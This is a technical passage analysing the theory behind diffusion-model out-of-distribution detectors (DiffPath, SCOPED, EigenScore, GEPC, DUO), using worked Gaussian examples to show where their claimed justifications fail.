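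Two Gaussians with means $a$ and $b$ and variance 1 in every direction provide a check. Their divergence is $\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2$. With $\beta_t=2$, their noise predictions at the same point differ by $\sigma_t e^{-t}(a-b)$. The correct weight gives $\lVert a-b\rVert^2\int_0^\infty e^{-2t}dt=\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2$, which matches the divergence. The printed weight adds a factor of $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}$ inside the integral and gives $\lVert a-b\rVert^2/3$. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem in terms of denoising errors, and its weight also agrees with the squared noise level.

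The correct weight emphasizes low noise levels much more than the printed one does, and at $\sigma_t=0.01$ it is 100 times as large. The error does not affect DiffPath's results, because its statistics weight all the visited noise levels equally.

### One network in place of two

The theorem compares two score functions at the same points. An unsupervised detector cannot do this, because it would need a second model trained on the outliers. DiffPath instead applies one network to different inputs along different paths and compares the sizes of its outputs.

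Heng and colleagues bridge part of this gap by arguing that the difference between the norms of two score functions should grow with the divergence. But the theorem contains the norm of a difference, and the two quantities are related in only one direction:

$$\big|\,\lVert u\rVert-\lVert v\rVert\,\big|\le\lVert u-v\rVert .$$

Vectors with different norms must differ, but different vectors can have the same norm. For example, two vectors of norm 10 that point in opposite directions are 20 apart. A large divergence therefore does not imply that the score norms differ, even when both score functions are known exactly.

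Using a single network needs a separate argument. Heng and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the base model reaches roughly Gaussian endpoints even from unfamiliar images. But many different maps turn images into something that looks like noise, so a roughly Gaussian endpoint does not show that the predictions along the way are correct.

For any fixed function of the input, the divergence between its outputs for two distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions themselves. So if inliers and outliers have different path statistics, they must be different distributions, just as they must be if their images differ in average brightness. But different distributions can have equal path statistics, as photographs and their negatives do under DiffPath-1D. Heng and colleagues also read the theorem as showing that inliers and outliers have different norms, which is therefore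 too strong.

### The Gaussian example, worked twice

Heng and colleagues support their interpretation with an example that has an exact solution. The data follow $N(a,I)$, a Gaussian with mean $a$ and variance 1 in every direction, and $\beta_t=2$. Noising shrinks the mean to $ae^{-t}$ and leaves the variance at 1, so the score function is $-x+ae^{-t}$. The probability-flow equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x-\nabla\log p_t(x)=-ae^{-t}.$$

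Every sample moves in the same direction at the same speed, $\lVert a\rVert e^{-t}$, and the second derivative has the same length. These statistics therefore depend on $\lVert a\rVert$, the distance from the mean to the origin. Gaussians centred at $a$ and $-a$ have identical statistics, however far apart they are. This is a counterexample to Heng and colleagues' conclusion that the statistics should separate two Gaussians better as the Gaussians move apart.

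Another difference is that the example measures $dx/dt$, whereas DiffPath adds up noise predictions. Along this path the noise prediction is $\sigma_t(x_0-a)$, where $x_0-a$ is the input's offset from the mean of its own distribution. For samples from $N(a,I)$, this offset has the same distribution whatever $a$ is. If every dataset had its own perfect model, DiffPath's $S_1$ and $S_2$ therefore could not separate two such Gaussians that differ only in their mean.

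Now run the example as the method actually works, with a single base model trained on $N(a_0,I)$. Every input then has the velocity $-a_0e^{-t}$, whichever distribution it came from, so $dx/dt$ contains no information. The state is $x_t=x_0-a_0(1-e^{-t})$, and the noise prediction is

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)=\sigma_t\,(x_t-a_0e^{-t})=\sigma_t\,(x_0-a_0).$$

The noise level $\sigma_t$ follows the same schedule for every input, so both statistics reduce to one distance:

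$$S_1=\lVert x_0-a_0\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2},\qquad S_2=\lVert x_0-a_0\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t(\partial_t\sigma_t)^2}.$$

Using few solver steps changes the constants, but both statistics remain proportional to the distance from the base model's mean. "Curvature" gives no information beyond "rate of change" here, because the path is straight and $S_2$ depends only on the noise schedule and that distance.

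The base model's log-density also depends only on this distance, since it equals $-\tfrac12\lVert x_0-a_0\rVert^2$ plus a constant. So in the only case that Heng and colleagues solve exactly, the statistics contain the same information as the likelihood. Fitting a density to the inliers' statistics amounts to testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the inliers.

An example shows what this test misses. Suppose the data have 100 dimensions and the inliers follow a Gaussian centred 5 units from $a_0$. The squared distance from $a_0$ averages $100+5^2=125$, so a typical inlier lies about 11.2 units from $a_0$. The table compares two kinds of outlier. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector that ranks inputs by the density of the inliers' distances, calculated with a normal approximation.

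| Where the outliers are centred | Distance from the inliers' mean | KL divergence | Typical distance from $a_0$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from $a_0$, on the opposite side | 10 | 50 | 11.2 | 0.50 |
| At $a_0$ itself | 5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | about 0.76 |

The detector cannot distinguish the outliers with four times the divergence from the inliers at all. A detector using both densities would separate either group of outliers from the inliers with an AUROC above 0.999.

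The same example shows that an endpoint can look like noise even when the input is out of distribution. The base model sends inputs from $N(b,I)$ to $N(b-a_0,I)$ instead of $N(0,I)$. In 3,072 dimensions, with $b$ at a distance of 5 from $a_0$, the endpoints have a typical length of 55.7, compared with 55.4 for true noise. If the shift were spread evenly over the pixels, each would move by only 0.09 standard deviations, too little to notice in a picture.

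### Noise predictions and denoising difficulty

The size of a noise prediction does have an exact meaning when a perfect model is applied to its own data. Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the noise prediction at $x_t$ and $d$ for the number of dimensions. Because a perfect model's $\hat\epsilon$ is the average of $\epsilon$ given $x_t$, the remaining error $\epsilon-\hat\epsilon$ averages to zero at every $x_t$. It is therefore uncorrelated with $\hat\epsilon$, and the squared lengths add:

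$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

Each of the $d$ coordinates of the noise has variance 1, so the left-hand side equals $d$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2=d-\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

The expected squared length of the noise prediction is the dimension $d$ minus the expected squared error in predicting the noise, which is the training loss at that noise level. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error $\gamma_t$ times as large in the reconstructed image, where $\gamma_t$ is the noise-to-signal ratio, so this loss also equals the squared denoising error divided by $\gamma_t^2$. For a 32×32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072. If the squared error is 30% of $d$, the mean squared length is about 2,150, which corresponds to a length of about 46.

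The formula starts from randomly noised images, but it also holds along the deterministic path, because a population of the model's own data has the same distribution at each $t$ under both processes. On average, the sum of $S_1^2$ over a path is the number of steps times $d$, minus the total error in predicting the noise. So for the model's own data, DiffPath's first statistic is on average the base model's training loss in another form. This applies only to the average, because a single image on a deterministic path has no true noise to compare the prediction with.

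If each dataset had its own model, easier data would have larger noise predictions. With one base model the order can reverse. Consider one-dimensional inliers with mean 0 and variance 4, a base model that has learned them perfectly, and outliers with mean 0 and variance 1. The outliers are easier to denoise because they vary less. At $\gamma=2$, the exact averages are:

| | Inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
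| Squared noise prediction, each with its own model | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Squared noise prediction on the path, base model | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Denoising error, each with its own model | 2 | 0.8 |
| Denoising error, base model | 2 | 1.25 |

The outliers have larger noise predictions than the inliers under the inliers' own model, but smaller ones under the base model. The outliers all lie close to the base model's mean, so they move slowly along their paths. Shoushtari and colleagues observed the same order in images. Both DiffPath statistics, the size of the noise predictions and the size of their changes, were lower for SVHN's plain house numbers than for CIFAR-10.

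The same calculation suggests which features of an image matter. Suppose the base model is a Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and an input lies $z_i$ standard deviations from the mean in that direction. On the exact path, that direction contributes

$$\hat\epsilon_i=z_i\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\gamma^2}} .$$

At $\gamma=1$, the factor is about 0.1 for a direction with variance 100 and 0.995 for one with variance 0.01. The likelihood gives $z_i^2$ the same weight in every direction, but the path statistic depends mainly on the directions in which the base model's data vary little. In photographs, these are mostly the directions of fine detail. An image with little fine detail would therefore have a small $S_1$ under such a model, whatever it depicts. Trained networks are not linear like the Gaussian model, so this result is a hypothesis to test on real detectors.

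Shoushtari and colleagues tried to remove the uncertainty about direction by using denoising error instead of the size of the noise prediction. In their form of the theorem, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|q_0)$ adds up the extra error that a perfect denoiser for $q_0$ makes on samples from $p_0$, compared with the perfect denoiser for $p_0$. The inliers' denoiser therefore does worse on outliers than the outliers' own denoiser would. From this they infer that the inliers' denoiser has a larger error on outliers than on inliers, which would give the detection score a fixed direction.

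This inference does not hold because the theorem compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two datasets. In the table, the base model's error on the outliers is 1.25, which is higher than the 0.8 of the outliers' own model but lower than the base model's error of 2 on the inliers.

A later paper with Shoushtari among its authors supplies the missing term. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, split the difference in error between outliers and inliers into two parts:

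$$\underbrace{1.25-2}_{\text{difference in error}}=\underbrace{(0.8-2)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{0.45}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

The numbers here come from the one-dimensional example. The difference in difficulty is the difference between the errors that each distribution would have under its own perfect denoiser, and it can be positive or negative. The mismatch is the mean squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noised outliers, so it is never negative. Only the mismatch comes from the divergence theorem. When outliers are easy enough to denoise, the difference in difficulty outweighs the mismatch.

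Javid and colleagues measured both parts with trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as inliers, SVHN as outliers, and a separate SVHN denoiser for the comparison. SVHN was easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18–51% of that advantage, so the models trained on CIFAR images reconstructed SVHN's house numbers better than CIFAR images. The estimated parts added up to within 8.3% of the observed difference at all noise levels tested. They had picked the two benchmark pairs with the most strongly reversed errors, so the result shows that the reversal has this cause in real networks, but not how common it is.

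### The optimal-transport interpretation

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest average squared displacement. Heng and colleagues describe their two statistics as the rate of change and curvature of the optimal-transport path from data to noise. They rely on *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues, 2022), which studies the map from each input to the endpoint of its path.

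For a Gaussian with mean $a$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Khrulkov and colleagues proved that this map is $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-a)$, which is also the optimal map. Noising leaves the principal axes of a Gaussian in place, so the equation stretches or shrinks each axis separately until the variance along it is 1. They conjectured that the map is at least approximately optimal for a very large class of distributions.

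The conjecture is false in its exact, general form. In *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*, Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022) use the known criterion that a smooth map is optimal only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues, at every point. If the conjecture held for a distribution and all its noised versions, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density would commute with the map's derivative matrix, meaning that they could be multiplied in either order with the same result. They construct a slightly distorted two-dimensional Gaussian for which the two matrices do not commute at the origin, so the conjecture must fail for that distribution or one of its noised versions. The conjecture does hold for Gaussians and radially symmetric distributions, and the necessary condition that the matrices commute also holds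 when the coordinates are independent. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* also concludes that the probability-flow equation does not generally give an optimal map.

The map could still be nearly optimal for images. Khrulkov and colleagues tested this first on synthetic data, with 100 random distributions in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions. They sampled points, followed each to its endpoint, and compared the total transport cost of this pairing with the lowest possible cost for any pairing of the same two sets of points. The largest relative difference was about $6\times10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

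Equal transport costs show only that no other pairing of the sampled endpoints would have had a lower cost. A map can pass this test on a finite set of points without being optimal everywhere. When Khrulkov and colleagues ran the test on Lavenant and Santambrogio's counterexample, the costs again agreed to within rounding error. They say this is because the proof shows a difference at only one point. But the matrices vary smoothly, so the failure to commute must extend to a region around that point, and the test did not detect it.

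The evidence from images is weaker still. Khrulkov and colleagues inverted 500 photographs each of cats, dogs and wild animals and found that the model's pairings were optimal in all three sets. Each photograph has 196,608 dimensions, and unrelated images and noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space that large, so a slight resemblance between an image and its own endpoint can be enough to make the pairing optimal. They call the exact match unsurprising with so few samples in so many dimensions.

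Decoding the same noise with different models often produced a cat, a dog and a wild animal with similar poses and textures. With a class-conditional model, the same noise gave a rooster and a pizza with matching textures. These pictures suggest that the endpoint preserves colour and texture across kinds of object. This is compatible with optimal transport in pixel space but does not establish it.

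Even an exactly optimal map would not support DiffPath's interpretation, because it would be optimal for the model's training distribution. DiffPath applies the map to other datasets, for which the optimal map to noise would generally be different.

The other reason is that an optimal map does not imply an optimal path. Khrulkov and colleagues make this distinction explicitly and claim optimality only for the map from start to end. On an optimal-transport path, each sample travels in a straight line at constant speed, whereas the paths of the probability-flow equation bend and change speed. If DiffPath measured the acceleration of an optimal-transport path, the value would be zero for every input, inlier or outlier.

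## Scores read at single noise levels, and what denoising error measures

A path-based detector has to take its steps in order, because each state depends on the one before. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use the same kind of network but do not follow a path. They add random noise to the input at a few levels and examine how the network responds at each. The computation at one level does not depend on the others, so a graphics card can process them all at once.

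These detectors are easiest to compare in the rescaled coordinates used above for DiffPath, where the noised input is $y=x_0+\gamma\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ is the ratio of noise to signal. The network's reconstruction of the clean input is

$$D(y)=y-\gamma\,\hat\epsilon(y),$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise prediction. A perfect network returns the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability given $y$.

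### The posterior covariance

The spread of those clean inputs around their average is the posterior covariance. An identity that Koichi Miyasawa published in 1961 gives it in terms of the denoiser's derivative:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid y]=\gamma^2\,\frac{\partial D(y)}{\partial y}=\gamma^2\left(I+\gamma^2\nabla^2\log p(y)\right).$$

Here $p(y)$ is the density of the noised data and $\nabla^2\log p$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its logarithm. The identity holds because moving $y$ slightly in one direction makes clean inputs on that side more probable and those on the other side less probable. The average of the clean inputs therefore moves a lot if they are widely spread in that direction, and hardly at all if they nearly coincide.

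Suppose the inliers are the two numbers −1 and 1, equally often, and $\gamma=1$. The perfect denoiser is then $D(y)=\tanh y$. At $y=0$, −1 and 1 are equally probable, and the slope and posterior variance are both 1. At $y=2$, the reconstruction is 0.96, the slope is 0.07, and the clean input was very probably 1.

The trace of the posterior covariance equals the expected squared error of the reconstruction at $y$, but only if the input came from the model's own data distribution. For an outlier, the trace still describes the model's uncertainty, but the actual error can be larger or smaller.

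For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries, so detectors estimate a few summaries of it rather than computing it in full for every input.

### SCOPED: score-function size against curvature

SCOPED, the detector of Barkley and colleagues, computes the ratio

$$T(y)=\frac{\lVert\nabla\log p(y)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(y)} .$$

The numerator is the squared size of the score function. The denominator is the total curvature of the log-density, which is large where the log-density bends sharply downwards. Over samples from $p$, the two have the same average. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, integration by parts gives

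$$\int p\,\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2=\int\nabla p\cdot\nabla\log p=-\int p\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p .$$

The posterior-covariance identity turns the ratio into a statement about noise predictions:

$$T(y)=\frac{\lVert\hat\epsilon(y)\rVert^2}{d-\operatorname{tr}\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid y]/\gamma^2},$$

with $d$ the number of dimensions. For a perfect model on its own data, as the last section showed, the squared noise prediction averages $d$ minus the expected error in predicting the noise. The denominator is that same quantity for one particular $y$. SCOPED therefore divides the squared length of a noise prediction by the length that the model's own uncertainty would lead one to expect.

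The numerator and denominator have equal averages, but the ratio is near 1 for each sample only if both also vary little from sample to sample. Barkley and colleagues expect this in high dimensions. Their example is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for which $T(x)=\lVert x\rVert^2/(d\sigma^2)$. With 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of $T$ is about 0.026, so nearly all samples fall between 0.92 and 1.08. At the centre, where the density is highest, $T$ is 0. SCOPED is thus a test of typicality, and in this example it uses exactly the same information as the likelihood.

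$T$ and the likelihood weight directions differently when their variances differ. For a Gaussian whose noised data have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, $T$ is a weighted average of the squared standardised coordinates, with weights proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. If there are two directions with variances 100 and 1, the second gets 99% of the weight, whereas the likelihood would weight them equally. SCOPED and DiffPath's sum of noise predictions both emphasise low-variance directions, which in photographs are mostly fine detail.

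The trace in the denominator involves one derivative per dimension. SCOPED avoids computing each one by using Hutchinson's estimator (1989), which needs only products of the matrix with random vectors. If $v$ has independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, then $v^{\mathsf T}Av$ averages to the trace of $A$. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has trace 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3, which average 5. For a network, multiplying the matrix of derivatives by one vector requires one Jacobian–vector product, which takes about as much compute as one function evaluation. SCOPED typically uses one random vector per noise level, so each level takes the equivalent of two evaluations.

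The theoretical value of 1 applies when the base model has learned the inlier distribution. In the image experiments, the base model was trained on CelebA faces regardless of the inliers, so 1 is not a usable reference point. Barkley and colleagues therefore fit a kernel density to the inliers' values of $T$ and score a new input by the negative log-density of its $T$. They do this at step 1, where almost all fine detail survives, and at step 300, where coarse structure dominates. The final score is the larger of the two, so an input that looks unusual at either level scores high.

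Using two noise levels hedges against choosing a poor one, since the better level depends on the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, moving a single-level version from step 200 to step 300 raised the AUROC from 0.280 to 0.867 when CelebA images were the outliers, but lowered it from 0.964 to 0.774 when SVHN images were. The theory does not explain which level suits which outliers.

The ratio is also multiplied by +1 or −1, the sign of the sum of the score function's components. This sign shows whether the score function points towards a brighter or a darker image overall, and DiffPath-6D gets similar information from its sum of first powers. Barkley and colleagues add the factor to correct a "sign ambiguity", arguing that squaring the numerator discards a sign that the trace retains. However, the ratio is already unambiguous without it. Its denominator is negative where the log-density curves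 upwards on balance, as it can between two clusters, and that is information about the input. Across 25 choices of two noise levels, the factor raised the average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.842, although it lowered the result on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

### EigenScore: the leading directions of uncertainty

EigenScore, a detector from Shoushtari and colleagues, uses the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which are the variances along its most uncertain directions. Summing all the variances would lose how they are distributed across directions. EigenScore requires a base model trained on the inliers.

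The algorithm never forms the matrix. It starts with $K$ random directions, usually three, and nudges the noised input a small distance $c$ forwards and backwards along each. The difference between the two reconstructions, divided by $2c$, approximates the product of the denoiser's derivative with that direction. The directions in which the reconstruction moves most grow at the expense of the others. After each round the algorithm makes the resulting vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and then repeats the procedure. Once the directions $v_k$ have settled, the eigenvalues are

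$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{\gamma^2}{2c}\,\big\lVert D(y+c\,v_k)-D(y-c\,v_k)\big\rVert .$$

EigenScore adds up the leading eigenvalues at each noise level, standardises each sum using its mean and standard deviation on inliers, and adds the results. A higher total indicates a more abnormal input, so unlike DiffPath and SCOPED, EigenScore flags only high totals.

The method is slow. Each round takes 600 function evaluations, because it combines three directions, two nudges, 20 draws of noise and five noise levels. Javid and colleagues counted 7,000 evaluations for one image, compared with ten for DiffPath. Shoushtari and colleagues also chose the noise levels separately for each pair of datasets, using validation sets of 500 inliers and 500 outliers, which isn't possible for outliers nobody has seen. With CelebA as the outliers, they used level 100 when CIFAR-10 was the inlier dataset and levels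 450 and 500 when CIFAR-100 was.

They keep only the top eigenvalues because of a lemma that every eigenvalue approaches $\gamma^2$ as $\gamma$ grows, so the small ones would contain only noise. The lemma is false, and the error is in the last step of its proof. The proof bounds the second derivatives of the log-density by a constant divided by $\gamma^2$, but then takes $\gamma^2$ times that bound to approach zero, when it is constant. For one-dimensional inliers with variance 1, the posterior variance is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma=10$ this is 0.99, while the lemma implies a value near 100.

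Javid and colleagues prove the correct limit for mixtures of Gaussians. Under strong noise, the posterior covariance tends to the covariance of the inlier data as a whole. High noise levels are indeed useless for EigenScore, but the reason is that the covariance barely depends on the input, not that all directions become equally uncertain. Shoushtari and colleagues also cite a theorem of Ky Fan, by which the directions of the top $K$ eigenvalues capture at least as much variance as any other $K$ perpendicular directions. This does not justify the choice either, because outliers need not differ from inliers in the directions with the most variance.

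### GEPC: consistency under flips and rotations

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test a global property of the score function, whereas size and curvature are local. If a distribution gives every image the same density as its mirror image, then mirroring an image also mirrors the score function's output. The same holds for any rotation or shift $g$ that leaves the distribution unchanged.

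GEPC, short for group-equivariant posterior consistency, measures violations of this rule. It noises the image, transforms the result, evaluates the score function $s$, and undoes the transformation on the output. It then subtracts the score function at the untransformed image:

$$r_g(y)=g^{-1}s(g\,y)-s(y).$$

The seven transformations are a flip along each axis, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts in two directions, and the identity. GEPC averages the squared size of $r_g$ over them and divides by the squared size of the score function, which gives a relative violation. Each noise level takes eight function evaluations and no derivatives. Because $r_g$ is an image, it also shows where the violation occurs.

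Rouzoumka and colleagues motivate the test with a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The average squared size of its score function is $d/\sigma^2$, which doesn't depend on the mean. The residual for reversing the sign of every coordinate is $r_g=-2\mu/\sigma^2$, which is zero only if the mean is zero, so it can distinguish a centred Gaussian from a shifted one.

But this comparison uses a separate perfect model for each Gaussian, as Heng and colleagues' example for DiffPath did, whereas a detector has only one base model. If that model is the Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the residual is $-2\mu/\sigma^2$ for every input, so it can't distinguish inliers from outliers. GEPC then divides by the squared size of the score function, so its result varies with the input only through that size, which is the quantity the test was meant to improve on.

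The general theory also doesn't guarantee that outliers have large residuals. Rouzoumka and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the average residual of any dataset. The lower bound is $(\sqrt B-\sqrt E)^2$, where $B$ measures how strongly the dataset's true score function violates the symmetries and $E$ measures how much the network's error changes under the transformations. For outliers without the symmetries, $B$ is large, but $E$ can be equally large, which makes the bound zero. This happens when a network obeys the symmetries exactly by construction, since its residual is zero for every input. GEPC can work only because ordinary networks obey the symmetries imperfectly and violate them more on unfamiliar images.

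A further bound, for base models trained on other data, is meant to show that the residual grows with an input's distance from the training data. The bound is useful only if one constant, $m$, exceeds another, $L$. One assumption is that the score function changes by at most $Lr$ over a distance $r$ from the training data, and another is that it changes by at least $mr$. Together they imply that $m$ cannot exceed $L$, so the bound is never useful. Whether the residual is larger on outliers therefore has to be tested empirically. Rouzoumka and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail on data that lack the assumed symmetries. Photographs of faces already lack some of them, since the faces are almost never upside down.

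### Whether denoising error is larger on outliers

Shoushtari and colleagues present EigenScore as a refinement of denoising error, which they say is "systematically larger in expectation" for outliers. The inequality behind this claim, explained in the last section, shows that the inliers' denoiser has at least as large an average error on outliers as the outliers' own denoiser, but it doesn't compare errors on outliers with errors on inliers.

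An illustration in the paper has the same problem. It shows one CelebA face denoised by two models, one trained on CelebA and the other on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model gives blurrier reconstructions and larger eigenvalues. This compares two models on the same image, whereas a detector uses one model to score different images.

The comparison a detector needs is in Proposition 1 of Javid and colleagues, the general form of the split that the last section applied to one example. Write $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ for the perfect denoisers of inliers and outliers. For a noised outlier $y$ with clean version $x_0$,

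$$x_0-D_{\text{in}}(y)=\big[x_0-D_{\text{out}}(y)\big]+\big[D_{\text{out}}(y)-D_{\text{in}}(y)\big].$$

The first bracket averages to zero at each $y$, because $D_{\text{out}}(y)$ is the average of the clean outliers compatible with $y$. The mean squares of the two brackets therefore add. Subtracting the inliers' average error gives

$$\Delta_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\operatorname{tr}\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{out}}[x_0\mid y]-\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\operatorname{tr}\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{in}}[x_0\mid y]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\big\lVert D_{\text{out}}(y)-D_{\text{in}}(y)\big\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

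A positive $\Delta_{\text{error}}$ means that outliers have the larger average error. Of the two terms, only the difference in difficulty can be negative.

In an extreme one-dimensional case, the inliers and outliers both have mean 0, with variance 1 for the inliers and 0.01 for the outliers. The noise has variance 1. The inliers' denoiser is $y/2$, and the outliers' denoiser is about $0.0099\,y$.

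| Data | Denoiser | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Inliers' | 0.50 |
| Outliers | Inliers' | 0.2525 |
| Outliers | Outliers' own | 0.0099 |

The inequality of Shoushtari and colleagues holds, since 0.2525 is more than 0.0099. But the inliers' error is 0.50, which is higher than the outliers' 0.2525, so the ranking is reversed. The difference in difficulty is $0.0099-0.50=-0.490$. The mismatch is $(0.5-0.0099)^2\times1.01=0.243$, where 1.01 is the variance of the noised outliers, and it offsets only about half of that difference. A detector that averages each input's error over many draws of noise has an AUROC of about 0.06.

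Averaged over the noise, the error on an input $x$ is $(x^2+1)/4$. This grows with distance from the inliers' mean, so the outliers have low error because they all lie close to that mean. Shifting the outliers to a mean of 2 would raise their average error to 1.2525, above that of the inliers.

In several dimensions, denoising error depends on the match between the noise level and the scale of the data. Javid and colleagues solve the case where inliers and outliers are both Gaussian with the same mean. If the inliers have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the outliers have variance $\mu_i$ in that direction, the gap is

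$$\Delta_{\text{error}}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\lambda_i+\gamma^2}\right)^2(\mu_i-\lambda_i).$$

If the inliers have variances 4 and 0.25 and the noise variance is 1, the weights are 0.04 and 0.64, and the inliers' total error is 1. Outliers with half the variance in each direction have an error of 0.84, so the detector ranks them as more normal than the inliers. Outliers with the two variances exchanged have an error of 3.25. Denoising error detects this change of shape well because the exchange puts a large variance where the inliers have little. Halving the variance in one direction lowers the error by $\tfrac12\lambda_i\gamma^4/(\lambda_i+\gamma^2)^2$, which is greatest when $\lambda_i=\gamma^2$. The error at each noise level is therefore most sensitive to proportional changes in the directions whose variance matches the noise variance.

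The reversal also occurs outside the Gaussian case. In the trained networks discussed above, the mismatch offset at most about half of the advantage SVHN has from being easier to denoise. Plain denoising error also averaged an AUROC of only 0.652 in Shoushtari and colleagues' own comparison, which is hard to reconcile with outliers having systematically larger errors. But a reversed error can still be informative. An image has thousands of dimensions, so if it behaved like many independent copies of the one-dimensional example, the errors of each group would cluster tightly around different averages. A density fitted to the inliers' errors would then flag the outliers for their unusually small errors, while a rule that flags only large errors would miss them.

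The posterior covariance does not automatically fix this failure. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that a larger error implies a larger posterior covariance, because the error equals the covariance's average trace, but that equality holds only for the model's own data. In the one-dimensional example, the inliers' model has a posterior variance of 0.5 at every $y$, while its actual error on the outliers is 0.2525. If the outliers had a variance of 100 instead, the error would be 25.25 and the posterior variance would still be 0.5.

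This holds for all Gaussian inliers, in any number of dimensions. Their perfect denoiser is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere, and by the identity so is the posterior covariance. Inliers and outliers therefore get the same eigenvalues, and EigenScore would have an AUROC of 0.5. EigenScore can separate them only if the denoiser's derivative varies with the input, which requires non-Gaussian inliers.

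### Two sheets

Clusters are the simplest such structure. Javid and colleagues study inliers split evenly between two parallel flat sheets, and outliers on the plane midway between the sheets. Both groups have the same spread along the sheets, so only the coordinate across the sheets distinguishes them. If the sheets are at −1 and 1, this coordinate gives the two-number example above, with outliers at 0.

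With strong noise, a noised inlier could have come from either sheet. The denoiser averages the two possibilities and places its reconstruction near the middle, where the outliers lie, so the outliers have the smaller error. With weak noise, a noised inlier stays near its own sheet and the denoiser reconstructs it well, but it moves outliers to one sheet or the other. The posterior variance, by contrast, is greatest midway between the sheets, where both are equally plausible, and noised outliers land there more often than noised inliers.

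The numbers for the coordinate across the sheets are as follows. Each value is an average over the data and the noise.

| $\gamma$ | Error, inliers | Error, outliers | Posterior variance, inliers | Posterior variance, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The denoising error ranks the two groups correctly at $\gamma=0.5$ but wrongly at $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=2$. The posterior variance ranks them correctly at all three noise levels, though the difference between the groups is nearly zero at $\gamma=2$, as expected from the high-noise limit.

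Javid and colleagues' theorem generalises both patterns. The average error is smaller for outliers when the distance between the sheets is small enough relative to the noise, and larger when that distance is large enough. The trace of the posterior covariance is larger for outliers at every noise level. The sum of the top $K$ eigenvalues is also larger, as long as the uncertainty across the sheets can rank among the top $K$. That requires the $K$-th largest variance along the sheets, given $y$, to be less than a quarter of the squared distance between the sheets. In the example the limit is 1. If the data vary widely along many directions within each sheet, those directions can fill all $K$ places, and the sum then leaves out the uncertainty across the sheets.

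This result depends largely on where the outliers are. If they are moved to 5, outside both sheets, and the noise stays at $\gamma=1$, the denoiser assigns almost all posterior probability to the sheet at 1. Their posterior variance is then only about 0.001, compared with 0.45 for inliers, so a detector that flags large posterior variance would rank them as exceptionally normal. Their denoising error is about 16, which clearly identifies them as outliers. There is a case for using both scores, since posterior covariance detects inputs that fall between kinds of inlier and denoising error detects inputs that lie beyond them.

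### DUO: combining error with sensitivity

Javid and colleagues build a detector, DUO, on this analysis. DUO adds the denoising error to a measure of the network's sensitivity. Like EigenScore, it needs a base model trained on the inliers, but it measures sensitivity at a layer inside the network instead of at the output.

The method adds noise to the image and nudges the result forwards and backwards in 32 random directions, rather than searching repeatedly for the best directions as EigenScore does. It records how the values in the chosen layer change for each direction, giving a table with 32 rows. The sensitivity is the sum of the table's three largest squared singular values, which measure the strongest patterns of response. This takes $32\times2\times3=192$ function evaluations across three noise levels, and denoising errors at five levels bring the total to 197.

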